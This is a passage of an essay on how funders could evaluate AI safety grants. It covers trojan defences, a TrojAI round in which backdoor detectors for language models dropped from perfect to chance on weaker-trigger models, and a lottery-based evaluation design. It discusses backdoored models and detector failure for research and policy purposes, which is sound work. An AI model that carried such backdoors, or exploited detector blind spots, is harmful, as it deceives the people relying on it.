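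The overlap between safety research and work that makes models more capable is not always a problem. A model that understands instructions better will probably make fewer dangerous mistakes, which benefits people whether or not the work is called safety research. But a company would normally pay for that kind of improvement itself, so funding it with grants is a poor use of public money.

Other safety work doesn't improve capability. Reese and colleagues say that treating a model for trojans always reduces its accuracy on ordinary inputs somewhat, and that this loss brings no benefit if the model had no trojan. A funder can check whether a defence improves capability by asking applicants to test the same model with and without it. If attacks succeed less often with the defence, and general ability stays level or falls slightly, the defence has improved only security.

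Research can also make weak safeguards look strong. In one TrojAI round on language models, four teams' best detectors perfectly distinguished clean models from tampered ones. Testers then ran these detectors on twelve models whose triggers worked less reliably, and the worst did about as well as guessing. A seller who quoted only the perfect score could persuade a buyer to trust a tampered model. The sample was small, and in an earlier round with smaller models, most detectors lost little accuracy on the same kind of test. Still, the public learned about the failure because a government programme paid people to look for it and published the results. Funders could reduce false confidence by setting aside part of each budget for attacks on the defences they fund.

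Making AI more reliable can also encourage people to use it in riskier settings. GARD aimed to make AI suitable for situations where an enemy is trying to deceive it. If a defence halves the failure rate and the armed forces respond by using the system three times as often, the number of failures rises by half. The extra failures may be acceptable if the alternative is an even less reliable system or a tired soldier, but a funder that looks only at the failure rate will overlook them.

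### An evaluation a funder could run

A funder could learn much more about its grants by also tracking the applicants it rejects. For example, a programme that supports 40 projects a year could fund the 20 best proposals outright and award the other 20 grants by lottery among the next 40. The lottery's 20 winners and 20 losers would differ only by chance, so comparing them would show the grants' effect more clearly than comparing applicants accepted and rejected on reviewers' scores. The Volkswagen Foundation has already used a lottery to award research grants.

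The funder would contact the winning and losing teams one, three and five years later. It would record their papers, their members' jobs and any other funding, since Jacob and Lefgren's result suggests that many losing teams will have found some. For tools, it should count the organisations that confirm they use them, because download figures are easy to inflate. Developers could report what they had changed in their products and which research prompted the changes. Testers who didn't know which teams had won would attack both groups' defences on hidden models, as NIST did for TrojAI.

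The main difficulty is the number of projects. Suppose 10 percent of the losers' projects and 30 percent of the winners' projects lead to a tool that another organisation uses. The number needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 7.85 comes from the usual standards of an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. With rates of 0.1 and 0.3, n is about 59. One year's lottery would be far too small, but three years would give 60 projects in each group. Funders with smaller programmes could pool their results.

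Three rounds and five years of follow-up would take about seven years. A half-time researcher would cost £315,000 over that period, assuming a full-time rate of £90,000 a year with overhead. That is about 1 percent of the Alignment Project's fund, not counting the cost of the testers. To get enough answers from unsuccessful applicants, the funder could make a short yearly questionnaire a condition of applying.

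Even this design couldn't count harm that never happened. The testers could instead measure how much time and computing it takes to break a product before and after its developer adopts a funded defence. The lottery also covers only borderline proposals, and the best 20 might achieve more. If the winners publish a good tool, the losers will use it too, which would make the grants look less effective than they were. The funder would therefore also need to look for users outside both groups, including companies that never applied.
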